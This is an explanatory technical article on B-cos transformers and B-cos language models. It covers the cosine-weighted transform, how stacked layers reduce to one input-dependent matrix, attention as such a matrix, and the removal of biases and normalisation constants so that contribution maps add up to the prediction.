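# B-cos transformers and B-cos language models

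## How a B-cos layer works and why a stack of them is one linear map

B-cos transformers are neural networks for images and text in which every prediction splits exactly into contributions from the parts of the input. They are a variant of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The name refers to the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and its weights, and to an exponent, B, that sets how strongly this cosine affects the layer's output. For any input, the whole computation equals one matrix multiplied by that input, and training makes the matrix tend to resemble the features that matter for the task. The idea first appeared in convolutional image classifiers in 2022, then in vision transformers in 2023 and language models in 2025.

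A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a text and small square patches in an image. It assigns each token a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. The attention layer and the MLP each have a residual connection, which adds the input to the output. A final layer turns the vectors into output scores, called logits, with one per class in a classifier or one per possible next token in a language model.

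After a dozen such blocks, almost any token may have influenced any other, and the score alone doesn't show which words produced it. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, point to loan approvals, hiring and hate speech detection as uses where people need to know this and where laws such as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act often require an explanation. The common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that was not designed to provide one, for instance by masking words and measuring how the score changes. Such explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent what the model used. B-cos networks instead change the model itself, so that its computation determines how the score is split among the words.

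### The linear map inside an ordinary network

A unit in a conventional neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. The common ReLU activation passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, at the input (1, 1) the unit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) outputs 2, made up of 2 from the first input, −1 from the second and 1 from the constant. At (−1, 1) the sum inside is −2, so the output is zero, as if the weights and the constant were all zero. The unit therefore acts as a linear function plus a constant at each input, but the function and the constant depend on the input.

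Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, carried this bookkeeping through a whole network. For a fixed input, every hidden unit sits on one straight piece of its activation function, with a known slope and intercept. Replacing the activation with that straight piece makes each layer a matrix plus a constant, and substituting each layer into the next gives, for the output scores,

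f(x) = W(x)x + b(x).

Here W(x) is the product of the layers' weight matrices, rescaled by the slopes, and b(x) is the sum of the terms that do not multiply x. If two inputs put each hidden unit on the same piece, they have the same W and b.

One way to explain a prediction with W(x) is to take the row for the class of interest and multiply each entry by the matching input value to get that input's contribution. This has two problems. The first is that the contributions leave out the constant b(x), which belongs to no input feature and can be large. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gap between the two top-scoring classes came from b(x) in small image classifiers that still had biases. The constant accounted for most of the gap in models with batch or instance normalisation, two common kinds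 of normalisation layer, but was not decisive in models with layer normalisation. The contributions may therefore leave out the term that decided the prediction.

The other obstacle is that W(x) looks noisy. A linear classifier has to cancel distractors, such as the background of a photograph, so its best weights depend on them as well as on the object. In text, the results can be odd. Wang and colleagues show a conventional model that correctly labels a post as not toxic, even though the word "funny" contributes negatively to that label in W(x)x. In another post, the map highlights "why" and "smell".

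A function is dynamic linear if it can be written as f(x) = W(x)x, with no added constant. The formal definition in *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), which extends the B-cos design to networks for graph data, requires the matrix W(x) to depend only on the input and the model's parameters. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained the same form from unmodified Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, many of whose layers have no biases, so the property is not unique to B-cos networks. Golden froze the nonlinear factors (the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer and the gating term in each activation) at their values for one input sequence, then computed the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, of the resulting function. Multiplying this matrix by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of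 about one in a million at 32-bit precision, which the ordinary Jacobian, computed without freezing, does not do. The frozen Jacobian is valid only for the input used to compute it, so even a nearby input needs a new one.

It is easy to write a network's output as an exact linear map of its input. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y, and it divides every output score among the inputs in proportion to their squares, regardless of what the network computed. Almost any function that is zero at zero therefore meets the formal definition. How the matrix is derived and what its rows look like matter more than exactness. Groß and colleagues compare B-cos networks with ReLU networks on this basis. ReLU networks can be rewritten similarly, but their weights at a given input do not generally align with anything in it, which the B-cos transform is meant to change.

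### The B-cos transform

An ordinary linear unit without a bias computes the dot product wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), which is the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The unit can produce a large output from a poorly aligned input if its weight vector is long enough.

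Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, closed that route with two changes. They rescale the weight vector to length one, written ŵ, and multiply the result by an extra power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹.

When B = 1, the extra factor equals 1, so the unit is linear. The rest of the design depends on three properties of the B-cos unit.

The size of a B-cos unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input x. Since ŵ has length one, ŵᵀx equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), so the output has size ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ. This is at most ‖x‖ because |cos(x, ŵ)| is at most 1, and it equals ‖x‖ only when x and ŵ lie along the same line.

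Poor alignment reduces the output more as B grows, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. For large B, the output is near its maximum only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector.

The transform can also be written as a weight vector times the input, with no constant term. The cosine factor is a single number, so we can multiply it into the weights: B-cos(x; w) = w(x)ᵀx, where w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹ ŵ.

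For example, let x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let one unit have the weight (1, 0). Their dot product is 3 and their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A second unit has the weight (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as x.

| B | Cosine factor for weight (1, 0) | Output for weight (1, 0) | Output for weight (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 2.32 | 5 |
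| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 |

The aligned unit gives 5 at every B, while the misaligned unit's output falls from 60% of that to 36% as B goes from 1 to 2. At B = 1.1, a unit is close to an ordinary linear unit with normalised weights, and the misaligned unit loses only 5% of its linear output. An input with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 79% of its linear output at B = 1.1, but only 10% at B = 2. Wang and colleagues used 1.1 for their GPT-2 and Llama models and 1.25 or 1.5 for their text classifiers, whereas the usual value in vision is 2.

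### Multiplying the layers together

A layer holds many such units side by side. Stack their weight vectors as the rows of a matrix, scale each row by its own cosine factor, and the layer's output is W̃₁(x)x. A second layer receives a = W̃₁(x)x and computes W̃₂(a)a. Putting one into the other gives

W̃₂(a) W̃₁(x) x,

and the product of the two matrices is a single matrix. Further layers add further factors on the left, so a network of any depth still comes out as W(x)x.

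The example extends to two layers. With B = 2, suppose the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines with x = (3, 4) are 0.6 and 0.8, so the layer's matrix has 0.6 and 0.8 on the diagonal and its output is (1.8, 3.2). The second layer is one unit with weight (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with (1.8, 3.2) is about 0.991, so its effective weights are about (0.595, 0.793). Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives (0.357, 0.635). When this product is applied to the original input, the first coordinate contributes 1.07 and the second 2.54, which add up to the second layer's output, 3.61.

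The matrix is different for every input, so the network is not a linear classifier. The stack would reduce to one fixed matrix for all inputs only if B were 1 and there were no other nonlinearity. With B above 1, the layers are nonlinear even without activation functions. Böhle and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a nine-layer convolutional network at B = 2, without activation functions or normalisation. It reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which is about the level of a conventional 20-layer residual network (91.2%).

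A residual connection preserves this linear form. If a layer computes W(x)x and the connection adds x back, the result is (W(x) + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Two such layers in a row give (W₂ + I)(W₁ + I) = W₂W₁ + W₂ + W₁ + I. The four terms correspond to the routes through both layers, the second alone, the first alone, and neither. The single matrix for a deep transformer is a sum over all the routes by which a token's embedding can reach the output. Attention also has the form of an input-dependent matrix, so once the designers remove the constants from the remaining parts, the whole transformer reduces to a single input-dependent matrix.

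Multiplying an output score's row of W(x) entry by entry with the input gives the contribution map, which explains that score. For an image, a pixel's contribution is the sum of these products over its colour channels. For a text, a token's contribution is the dot product between its embedding and the matching part of the row. One forward pass fixes the cosine factors, and one backward pass, with those factors held constant, gives the row without writing out the full matrix. The same method works from any intermediate layer onwards, and *FaCT* (2025) uses it to compute how much each concept found inside a network adds to each output score.

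The contributions add up exactly to the score, a property called completeness, but removing a feature with zero contribution can still change the score. In the one-layer example at B = 2, the unit with weight (1, 0) outputs 1.8, and the contribution map assigns all of it to the first coordinate. Yet setting the second coordinate to zero would raise the output to 3, because the input would then align perfectly with the weight. The second coordinate affects the output through the cosine factor, which the map holds fixed.

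The complete split is not unique either. For the same unit, multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also sum to 1.8, so the case for preferring the B-cos split has to rest on tests. Wang and colleagues tested a B-cos version of BERT, a widely used text model, trained to detect hate speech. Their sequence pointing game joins passages of different classes and measures what share of the positive contribution falls on the right passage. A map that ignores the class would score 50. The B-cos contributions scored 77.6, and gradient times input scored 53.6 on the same model.

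### Why training aligns the weights

The argument that W(x) should look like something recognizable rests on the bound on each unit's output, since nothing described so far guarantees it. A unit gets close to its maximum only when its weights point along its input, and the network reaches its maximum only if every unit does. The training loss rewards a large score for the correct class. Böhle and colleagues reason that the easiest way to raise that score is to turn the weights towards the inputs of that class, and that with a higher B, any remaining misalignment lowers the output more. Since one weight vector cannot match thousands of different images, the most it can match is what the images of a class have in common, which is more often the object than the background.

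They illustrate this with a single unit that has to separate a cluster of red points from other points in two versions of the problem. The red cluster is the same in both versions, but the other points differ. At B = 1 the best weight vector marks the boundary between the classes, so it differs greatly between the two versions. As B rises, both solutions move to the direction of the red cluster, so the weight vector comes to describe the red class itself rather than its contrast with the other class.

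For deep networks this argument describes only a tendency, and measurements mostly support it. On CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues raised B from 1 to 2.5 and scored the maps on the grid pointing game, which tiles images of different classes and measures how much positive contribution falls on the correct tile. The scores rose significantly, but accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues measured the cosines between inputs and weights directly in BERT on 100 posts. Alignment was generally stronger at B = 1.5 and 2.5 than at B = 1 or in the conventional model, but at 2.5 some input-weight pairs aligned very badly, perhaps because weights that fit certain patterns closely fit others worse.

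Their ablations also help separate the effect of the exponent from that of the other changes. On the sequence pointing game, W(x)x from a conventional BERT scored 70.2, a B-cos BERT with B = 1 also scored 70.2, and the full model with B = 1.5 scored 77.6, so all of the gain came with the exponent. On comprehensiveness, the drop in predicted probability when the top-ranked tokens are masked, the same three models scored 44.9, 57.2 and 59.7, so most of the gain was already present at B = 1. How much alignment pressure contributes, relative to the other changes, therefore depends on the test.

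"Task-relevant" also means relevant to the training data, which may not be what a person would pick. Böhle and colleagues found units that respond to watermarks in a B-cos network trained on ImageNet. Watermarks are concentrated in a fraction of the classes, so they help the classifier, and the contribution maps showed these watermarks.

### Origin in convolutional networks

The 2022 paper dealt only with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Böhle and colleagues replaced every filter in four standard ImageNet classifiers with a B-cos version and removed the ReLU and batch normalisation layers. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points in one of the four and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points in the others. The extra arithmetic lengthened training and inference by up to 60%. Signals faded as they passed through many layers, so the researchers multiplied each layer's output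 by a fixed number, which leaves the linear form intact. They note that earlier work on decoupled networks had tried an equivalent of B = 2, aiming for accuracy rather than explanation. They left open how to build the transform into a transformer and took up that question the following year.

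## Self-attention as an input-dependent linear map

Most parts of a vision transformer have a counterpart in a convolutional network, so the 2022 B-cos design carries over to them fairly directly. Attention has no such counterpart. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele observed in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) that attention, even in conventional transformers, is already an input-dependent matrix times the input, although it multiplies functions of the input by each other and applies an exponential. They changed it mainly to make that matrix interpretable.

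### One head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. Suppose one head receives the vectors x₁, …, xₙ of n tokens, and let X denote all of them together. The head multiplies each xᵢ by three weight matrices, Q, K and V, to get the token's query Qxᵢ, key Kxᵢ and value Vxᵢ.

Queries and keys determine how much of every other token's value each token receives. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a tutorial on the mathematics of transformers, explains why a token needs both a query and a key. If one vector served as both, the score between two tokens would be the same in both directions, but one word may depend on another without the reverse being true.

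The score of token j for token i is the dot product sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)ᵀ(Kxⱼ), which most implementations also divide by a fixed number. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

These weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted accordingly:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ.

If A(X) is the matrix of attention weights aᵢⱼ, the output for all tokens is A(X)VX, where V acts on each token's vector and A(X) mixes the results across tokens. Setting W(X) = A(X)V gives W(X)X, the same form as a B-cos layer. When the token vectors are stacked in one column, W(X) is a block matrix whose block from token j to token i is aᵢⱼV.

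For example, let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1), let Q and K leave vectors unchanged, and let V double the first coordinate. Token 2's attention scores are 1 for token 1 and 2 for itself, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The values are (2, 0) and (2, 1), so the output for token 2 is (2, 0.73). Token 1 contributes 0.54 to the first coordinate of this output, and token 2 contributes 1.46.

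If x₁ changes to (3, 0), its score with token 2 rises to 3, the two weights swap, and the first coordinate of the output becomes 4.92. The old matrix would give 3.08 for the new input because it contains the old weights. If A(X) were constant, the head would be an ordinary linear layer. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) notes that researchers consider the dependence of A(X) on the input the backbone of the mechanism.

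A bias on the values would break the form W(X)X. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a constant added to every value is added unchanged to every output and cannot be attributed to any token. A bias on the queries or keys preserves this form because it changes only the attention weights, and the output is still a weighted sum of the values. Designers can therefore put constants, normalisation and position terms inside the softmax, and the tokens' contributions will still sum to the full output.

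### Several heads and the output projection

With H heads, each head h has its own matrices and its own attention weights aʰᵢⱼ. The layer joins the heads' outputs for a token end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, the output projection U. If U is cut into blocks U₁, …, U_H, one for each head, the layer's output for token i is

Σⱼ ( Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ Uₕ Vₕ ) xⱼ.

The bracketed term is the block of W(X) that maps token j's vector to its contribution to token i's output. The residual connection adds the identity matrix to the blocks where i = j. Although the attention weights are all positive, the matrices UₕVₕ can turn a token's vector in any direction. Two heads may therefore attend strongly to the same token but have outputs for it that cancel, so that the token contributes nothing through attention.

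Replacing U by a B-cos transform multiplies each of its rows by a cosine factor, so the layer remains an input-dependent matrix. Each factor depends on all the heads, so the tokens that one head attends to can weaken another head's contribution. The contribution map treats these factors as fixed, as it does in every B-cos unit.

### Which projections become B-cos transforms

Every transformer's self-attention can be written as an input-dependent linear map, but this does not by itself make the matrix interpretable. Böhle and colleagues wanted each layer, like the B-cos unit, to have a bounded output that reaches its maximum only when the weights align with the input. They also wanted the size of that output to carry through to the final score. Standard attention meets these conditions only in part. The attention weights cannot exceed 1, but the value and output projections, V and U, are unbounded,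 so training can increase the output by scaling them up without aligning them with the input.

They therefore replaced V and U by B-cos transforms and left Q and K linear. Large queries and keys cannot inflate the output, because the softmax keeps the weights between 0 and 1 whatever the scores are. Aligning Q and K with the input would not make W(X) look more like the input either, because the two matrices affect W(X) only through the numbers aᵢⱼ.

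The condition on size required another change. A vision transformer normally applies layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, before the attention layer. This erases the size of the previous layer's output, so a well-aligned earlier layer no longer raises the final score. Without any normalisation, the attention scores can become so extreme that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and passes back almost no training signal. The researchers therefore kept the normalisation for the queries and keys but computed the values from the unnormalised vectors.

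To separate the effects of these changes, an ablation on ImageNet compared three versions of attention in small B-cos transformers: standard attention, attention with the moved normalisation and B = 1 in the value and output projections, and the same with B = 2. Both versions with the moved normalisation were significantly more accurate than standard attention, especially when the transformer received features from early layers of a convolutional network. Accuracy was about the same with B = 1 and B = 2. In one model with standard attention, the vectors on the residual connection were about 100,000 times as large as those from the attention layers, so attention barely affected the result. With the moved normalisation and B = 2, the two were similar in size.

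The gain in accuracy therefore came from the position of the normalisation, not from alignment pressure inside attention. The evidence on interpretability is a set of example images, which look similarly detailed for B = 1 and B = 2. The rest of both networks used B = 2, which Böhle and colleagues think already induces enough alignment.

In *B-cos Alignment*, the longer 2023 follow-up, Böhle and colleagues made only the output projection a B-cos transform. Keeping the queries, keys and values linear gave the best results, perhaps because linear projections are more compatible with the softmax. That could well explain the queries and keys, but the values never pass through the softmax, so only the experiments support keeping them linear.

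For language models, Wang and colleagues instead replaced all linear transformations in the transformer blocks, including those for queries and keys. They also removed all biases from attention, although completeness requires this only for the values and the output projection.

| Design | Queries and keys | Values | Output projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vision transformer paper, Böhle and colleagues | Linear | B-cos | B-cos |
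| *B-cos Alignment*, Böhle and colleagues | Linear | Linear | B-cos |
| *B-cos LM*, Wang and colleagues | B-cos | B-cos | B-cos |

All three designs give an exact W(X)X. They differ in how much pressure they put on the individual projections to align with their inputs.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

Token j adds aᵢⱼVxⱼ to the output for token i, so a token with a large attention weight aᵢⱼ and a value Vxⱼ near zero adds almost nothing. The weights alone can therefore mislead as explanations, although they have long been used that way, with a large aᵢⱼ taken to mean that token j mattered to token i. *RIFT* (2026), which introduces a measure of influence between tokens, notes that language models place disproportionate attention on early tokens, known as attention sinks. A large weight on such a token need not mean a large contribution.

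The reverse problem arises when two tokens have the same value vector. Moving attention weight from one to the other doesn't change the output, so we cannot determine from the output which token the head "really" used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes more generally that quite different attention weights can give identical or nearly identical predictions.

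Attention weights also cannot be negative, and they are the same for every class. Böhle and colleagues show photographs of several birds or two dogs in which attention highlights all the animals, while the rows of W(x) for different classes highlight different ones. Attention therefore scores about the same as a uniform map in pointing games, which require class-specific maps.

In deeper layers, each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a weight on the fifth position is no longer a weight on the fifth word. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace these mixtures back to the input. It averages the heads' attention matrices in each layer to get Āₗ and multiplies the layers together:

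R = ∏ₗ (Āₗ + I)/2.

Rollout represents the residual connection by the identity matrix I and fixes its share at one half in every layer. In the model whose residual vectors were 100,000 times as large as its attention outputs, the correct share would have been almost one.

The full B-cos matrix for a vision transformer is a similar product, with one matrix for tokenization, one for each attention layer and each MLP, and one for the classifier. Rollout replaces each attention matrix with the averaged attention weights and every other matrix with the identity, so it omits the values, the output projections and the MLPs. Böhle and colleagues therefore describe their method as filling in the blanks in rollout.

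In models that predict the next token, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens have more paths to the last position than late ones. *RIFT* reports that these extra paths distort scores that sum over all paths. W(X) also sums over all paths, but its terms can be positive or negative and may cancel, whereas the terms in rollout can only accumulate. However, the terms in W(X) are not guaranteed to cancel by the right amount.

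Post-hoc methods also go beyond raw attention weights. Some multiply each weight by the length of the transformed value vector, and others decompose a whole layer's output by token. Relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through attention and MLPs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, its version for transformers conserves the total at each layer. Relevance propagation can therefore account for a transformer's full score without a B-cos network.

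### How little exactness requires

A score f(x) can always be written exactly as a row vector times the nonzero input x, for example with the row f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖². This is possible because exactness imposes only one condition on the row, which has 393,216 entries for a text of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each.

The same is true of one-dimensional functions. Wang and colleagues note that the sigmoid, a common activation function that is not zero at zero, can also be written as a weight times its input, with the weight sigmoid(x)/x. This is exact for every nonzero x. But the weight is about 50 at x = 0.01 and about −50 at x = −0.01, although the sigmoid hardly changes between the two. They removed activations that are not zero at zero from the classification layers, partly because these weights made the explanations numerically unstable.

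The B-cos matrix is the product of the layers' own matrices, so its partial products must reproduce every intermediate activation as well as the final score. The row f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² also gives the correct final score when multiplied by x, but it is not built from the layers' matrices.

This still does not determine how to divide the output among the inputs when a network multiplies two functions of its input. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at the point (2, 3). The row (3, 0) treats x₂ as the weight and assigns all 6 to x₁, while the row (0, 2) treats x₁ as the weight and assigns all 6 to x₂. Both rows reproduce the output exactly and follow the computation. The gradient, (3, 2), assigns 6 to each input, so the contributions sum to 12, twice the output.

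Attention multiplies weights that depend on the input by values that also depend on it. Writing this product as A(X)VX treats the attention weights as coefficients and the values as the quantity to be attributed. This is a natural choice because the head adds the value vectors together, but it means that queries and keys receive no credit by construction.

This particular W(X) must therefore be justified by alignment and by tests. On comprehensiveness, the masking test, Wang and colleagues' hate speech model scored 59.7 with W(X)X and 44.9 with gradient times input. The gradient includes the effect of queries and keys, so including that effect does not by itself give a better ranking. But the gradient also treats the cosine factors differently from W(X), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

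### Words that only redirect attention

An attention head could take the phrase "not good" as input and output a single number for positive sentiment. If "not" has the value 0 and "good" has the value 1, and the key of "not" gives it an attention weight of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for "good", the output is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If "not" is replaced with a neutral word that also has the value 0 but receives less attention, so that the weight on "good" is 0.8, the output becomes 0.8.

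The word "not" lowers the output by 0.6, but its contribution is 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the contribution map assigns the entire output of 0.2 to "good". The contributions sum to the output and follow the computation exactly, but a reader who saw only the map would conclude that "not" played no part.

Other measures give different answers for the same head:

| Measure | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
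| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Contribution in W(X)X | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in output compared with a neutral word | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

To compute the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, one starts with a text of neutral words, replaces them with the real words one at a time, and averages each word's effect over all possible orders. Here this divides the total effect among the words, and "not" receives a negative share. But the method requires running the model on many altered texts, and the result depends on which word is treated as neutral.

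Derivatives can also be used to pass credit through the softmax, as in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). If a head gives token j the weight aⱼ and the value vⱼ, and its output is o, then the derivative of the output with respect to that token's score is aⱼ(vⱼ − o). For "not" this is 0.8 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.16, and for "good" it is 0.16. A token with a value of zero can thus receive credit or blame for drawing attention away from the others. But the derivative is accurate only for small changes. Replacing the neutral word with "not" raises the score by 2.77, so the derivative predicts a drop of 2.77 × 0.16 = 0.44, while the actual drop is 0.6.

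A token's contribution to this head is the amount by which the output would fall if the token's value became zero while all the attention weights stayed the same. For "not" that amount is zero, so the contribution map is still correct in this narrower sense. The map shows only what the head added up for the given text. Finding the effect of an intervention, such as replacing a word, requires running the model again or predicting the result.

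*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) takes the second route. Its method learns to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict the effect of deleting parts of the text, and it performs about as well as methods that need much more computation. Attention weights can therefore help predict the effects of interventions, even though they are poor measures of contribution on their own.

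The distinction matters when people use a contribution map to decide which words to change or ignore, and a standard test, sufficiency, may miss the problem. Sufficiency measures how far the predicted probability drops when only the top-ranked tokens remain, so lower scores are better. In the example, keeping "good" and masking "not" would raise the output if the mask attracts as little attention as the neutral word. The map would then score well even though it omits "not". Wang and colleagues report negative sufficiency scores for B-cos BERT on all three of their datasets, which means predictions became more confident with fewer words. Either redirected attention or the removal of words with negative contributions could produce such scores.

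Unlike in the example, the word "not" usually has a nonzero value in a real transformer, so it also contributes directly. An early layer may copy information from "not" into the position of "good", in which case the map attributes some of what later layers take from that position to "not". The map leaves out only the influence that "not" has through queries and keys. The same is true of the marker token at the start of each text, which BERT uses to make its prediction. Its query helps select which words the model uses, but the map attributes to it only what its own vector adds.

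Wang and colleagues make the closest published observation when they discuss "not good" among the limitations of B-cos language models. The phrase tends to receive a score that fits its meaning, but the scores of the two words vary with context. "Good" can score positive in one text and negative in another, even when the overall sentiment is the same. They see similar problems in other methods and attribute them to the general limits of token-level explanations, without singling out attention. Routing through queries and keys is one possible cause. Replacing "not" twice, once with the attention weights frozen and once with them free to change, would show how much of its effect passes through the queries and keys.

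## Removing constants: biases, normalisation, activations and the training loss

Without biases on the values and the output projection, attention adds no constants to the output. Other parts of a standard transformer do, and a single constant is enough to break completeness. Suppose the first of two layers outputs W₁(x)x + c. The second layer multiplies all of this by its own matrix, which gives

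W₂W₁x + W₂c.

The term W₂c can't be attributed to any input feature. In a deeper network, each later layer multiplies it again, and the result is part of b(x). Because W₂ depends on the input, the term changes with the input, so we can't measure it once and subtract it from every score.

In the earlier two-layer example with x = (3, 4) and B = 2, the two contributions added up to the output, 3.61. Adding a constant of 1 to the first hidden unit raises the output to 4.23. The inputs now account for 3.63 of this, and the remaining 0.60 comes from the constant.

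Some earlier methods divide the biases among the input features, but Wang and colleagues consider this far from straightforward. B-cos networks have no biases to divide, although a network converted from a pretrained one may lose them gradually. In *B-cos Alignment*, Böhle and colleagues measured how removing biases affects accuracy by training 11 conventional convolutional networks on ImageNet without them. The B-cos versions were 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points less accurate than the published networks with biases. Compared with the bias-free networks, they ranged from 0.6 points worse to 6.2 points better. These figures imply that removing the biases lowered the conventional networks' accuracy by between 0.8 points (VGG-11) and 7.3 points (ResNet-101). The researchers call the benefit of biases minor, but that description fits the five networks that lost 2.6 points or more less well than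 the six that lost at most 1.6.

### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, rescales a token's vector x, which has d coordinates. It subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ(x), multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ(x) + β.

The constant β has to go, but the mean can stay because it is a linear function of the input. If **1** is a column of d ones, then μ = **1**ᵀx/d, and subtracting μ from every coordinate is the same as multiplying x by the centring matrix I − **11**ᵀ/d. Without β, the layer becomes

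LN(x) = (γ/σ(x)) (I − **11**ᵀ/d) x,

where γ/σ(x) is a diagonal matrix. This is exactly dynamic linear. Implementations usually add a tiny number to the variance to avoid division by zero, but this only changes σ(x) and leaves no constant behind.

For example, x = (3, 1, 2) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so with γ = 1 the first output coordinate is 1/0.82 = 1.22. The three inputs contribute 2.45, −0.41 and −0.82 to it. The last two contributions come only from subtracting the mean. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips this subtraction and divides by the root mean square, so its matrix is diagonal.

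Batch normalisation usually adds a constant at inference even when β is zero. During training, it computes a mean and variance for each channel across a batch of images. At inference, it usually replaces them with running estimates m and s² saved from training, so the layer computes γ(x − m)/s + β. The fixed factor γ/s is harmless because it multiplies the input, but m no longer depends on the input, so −γm/s is a constant. Böhle and colleagues therefore removed both β and the subtraction of the mean. LayerNorm doesn't need the second change because, although it is nonlinear, it has no constant once β is removed.

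The measurements of b(x) in small CIFAR-10 classifiers, described earlier, covered five kinds of normalisation. The table shows how much of the score gap between the top two classes came from the constants.

| Normalisation | Values that share one mean and variance | Role of b(x) in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | One channel, all positions, all images in the batch | Most of the gap |
| InstanceNorm | One channel, all positions, one image | Most of the gap |
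| LayerNorm | All channels, all positions, one image | Not decisive |
| PositionNorm | All channels, one position, one image | Seemed to favour the second-ranked class |
| AllNorm | All channels, all positions, all images in the batch | Sometimes significant |

Despite its name, a transformer's LayerNorm corresponds to PositionNorm in the table, because it treats each token separately. The reassuring result for LayerNorm therefore does not apply to transformers. With PositionNorm, the constants counted against the class the model predicted, so a map that omitted them would overstate the evidence for that class.

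Another option is to remove normalisation. In their first vision transformer paper, Böhle and colleagues removed it from the MLPs and the values and kept it only for the queries and keys, where β does no harm. Without normalisation, the fixed factors that keep the signal from fading can be large. In the simple CIFAR-10 network from *B-cos Alignment*, the factor at B = 2 was about 89 per layer, and Böhle and colleagues divided the final output by about 63,000 to compensate.

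### What a fixed divisor leaves out

The contribution map treats σ(x) as a fixed number, although every coordinate of x affects it. In the example above, the third coordinate contributed −0.82 to an output of 1.22. Setting that coordinate to zero raises the output to only 1.34, rather than the 2.04 that a fixed σ would give, because σ rises from 0.82 to 1.25. Similarly, doubling x leaves the output unchanged because σ doubles too, whereas with σ fixed the output would double.

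Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this kind of error in GPT-2 Small, a conventional language model. They estimated how much each attention head directly adds to the score of the correct next token, holding σ fixed in the final normalisation layer. They then measured the actual effect by subtracting the head's output and recomputing σ. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect. This shows that the error from fixing σ can be large, but the figure can't be applied directly to B-cos maps, because the test covers whole heads and one normalisation layer, while a B-cos map covers tokens and fixes σ in every layer.

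GPT-2 models can also work without the changing divisor. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ(x) with a fixed average in one normalisation layer at a time, fine-tuning after each replacement. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the loss on held-out web text by only about 0.03 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although a few unusual sequences in another dataset caused extreme losses. In GPT-2 Small, the 49% error fell to zero. These models keep β, so their output still contains constants, whereas B-cos models remove the constants but keep the changing divisor.

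### Activations as gates

An activation function fits the dynamic linear form if we can write it as its input times a well-behaved factor, or gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. GELU, the smoother activation in BERT and GPT-2, is

GELU(x) = x · ½(1 + erf(x/√2)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. The gate is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It is 0.16 at x = −1, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.84 at x = 1. GELU is zero at zero and adds no constant, so Wang and colleagues kept it inside the transformer blocks.

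The gates also affect how many tokens stand out in the map. Wang and colleagues found that, with strong alignment pressure (B = 2.5), some B-cos layers produce very negative outputs. GELU's gate is almost zero for these outputs, so little of the signal passes through and the map becomes sparser.

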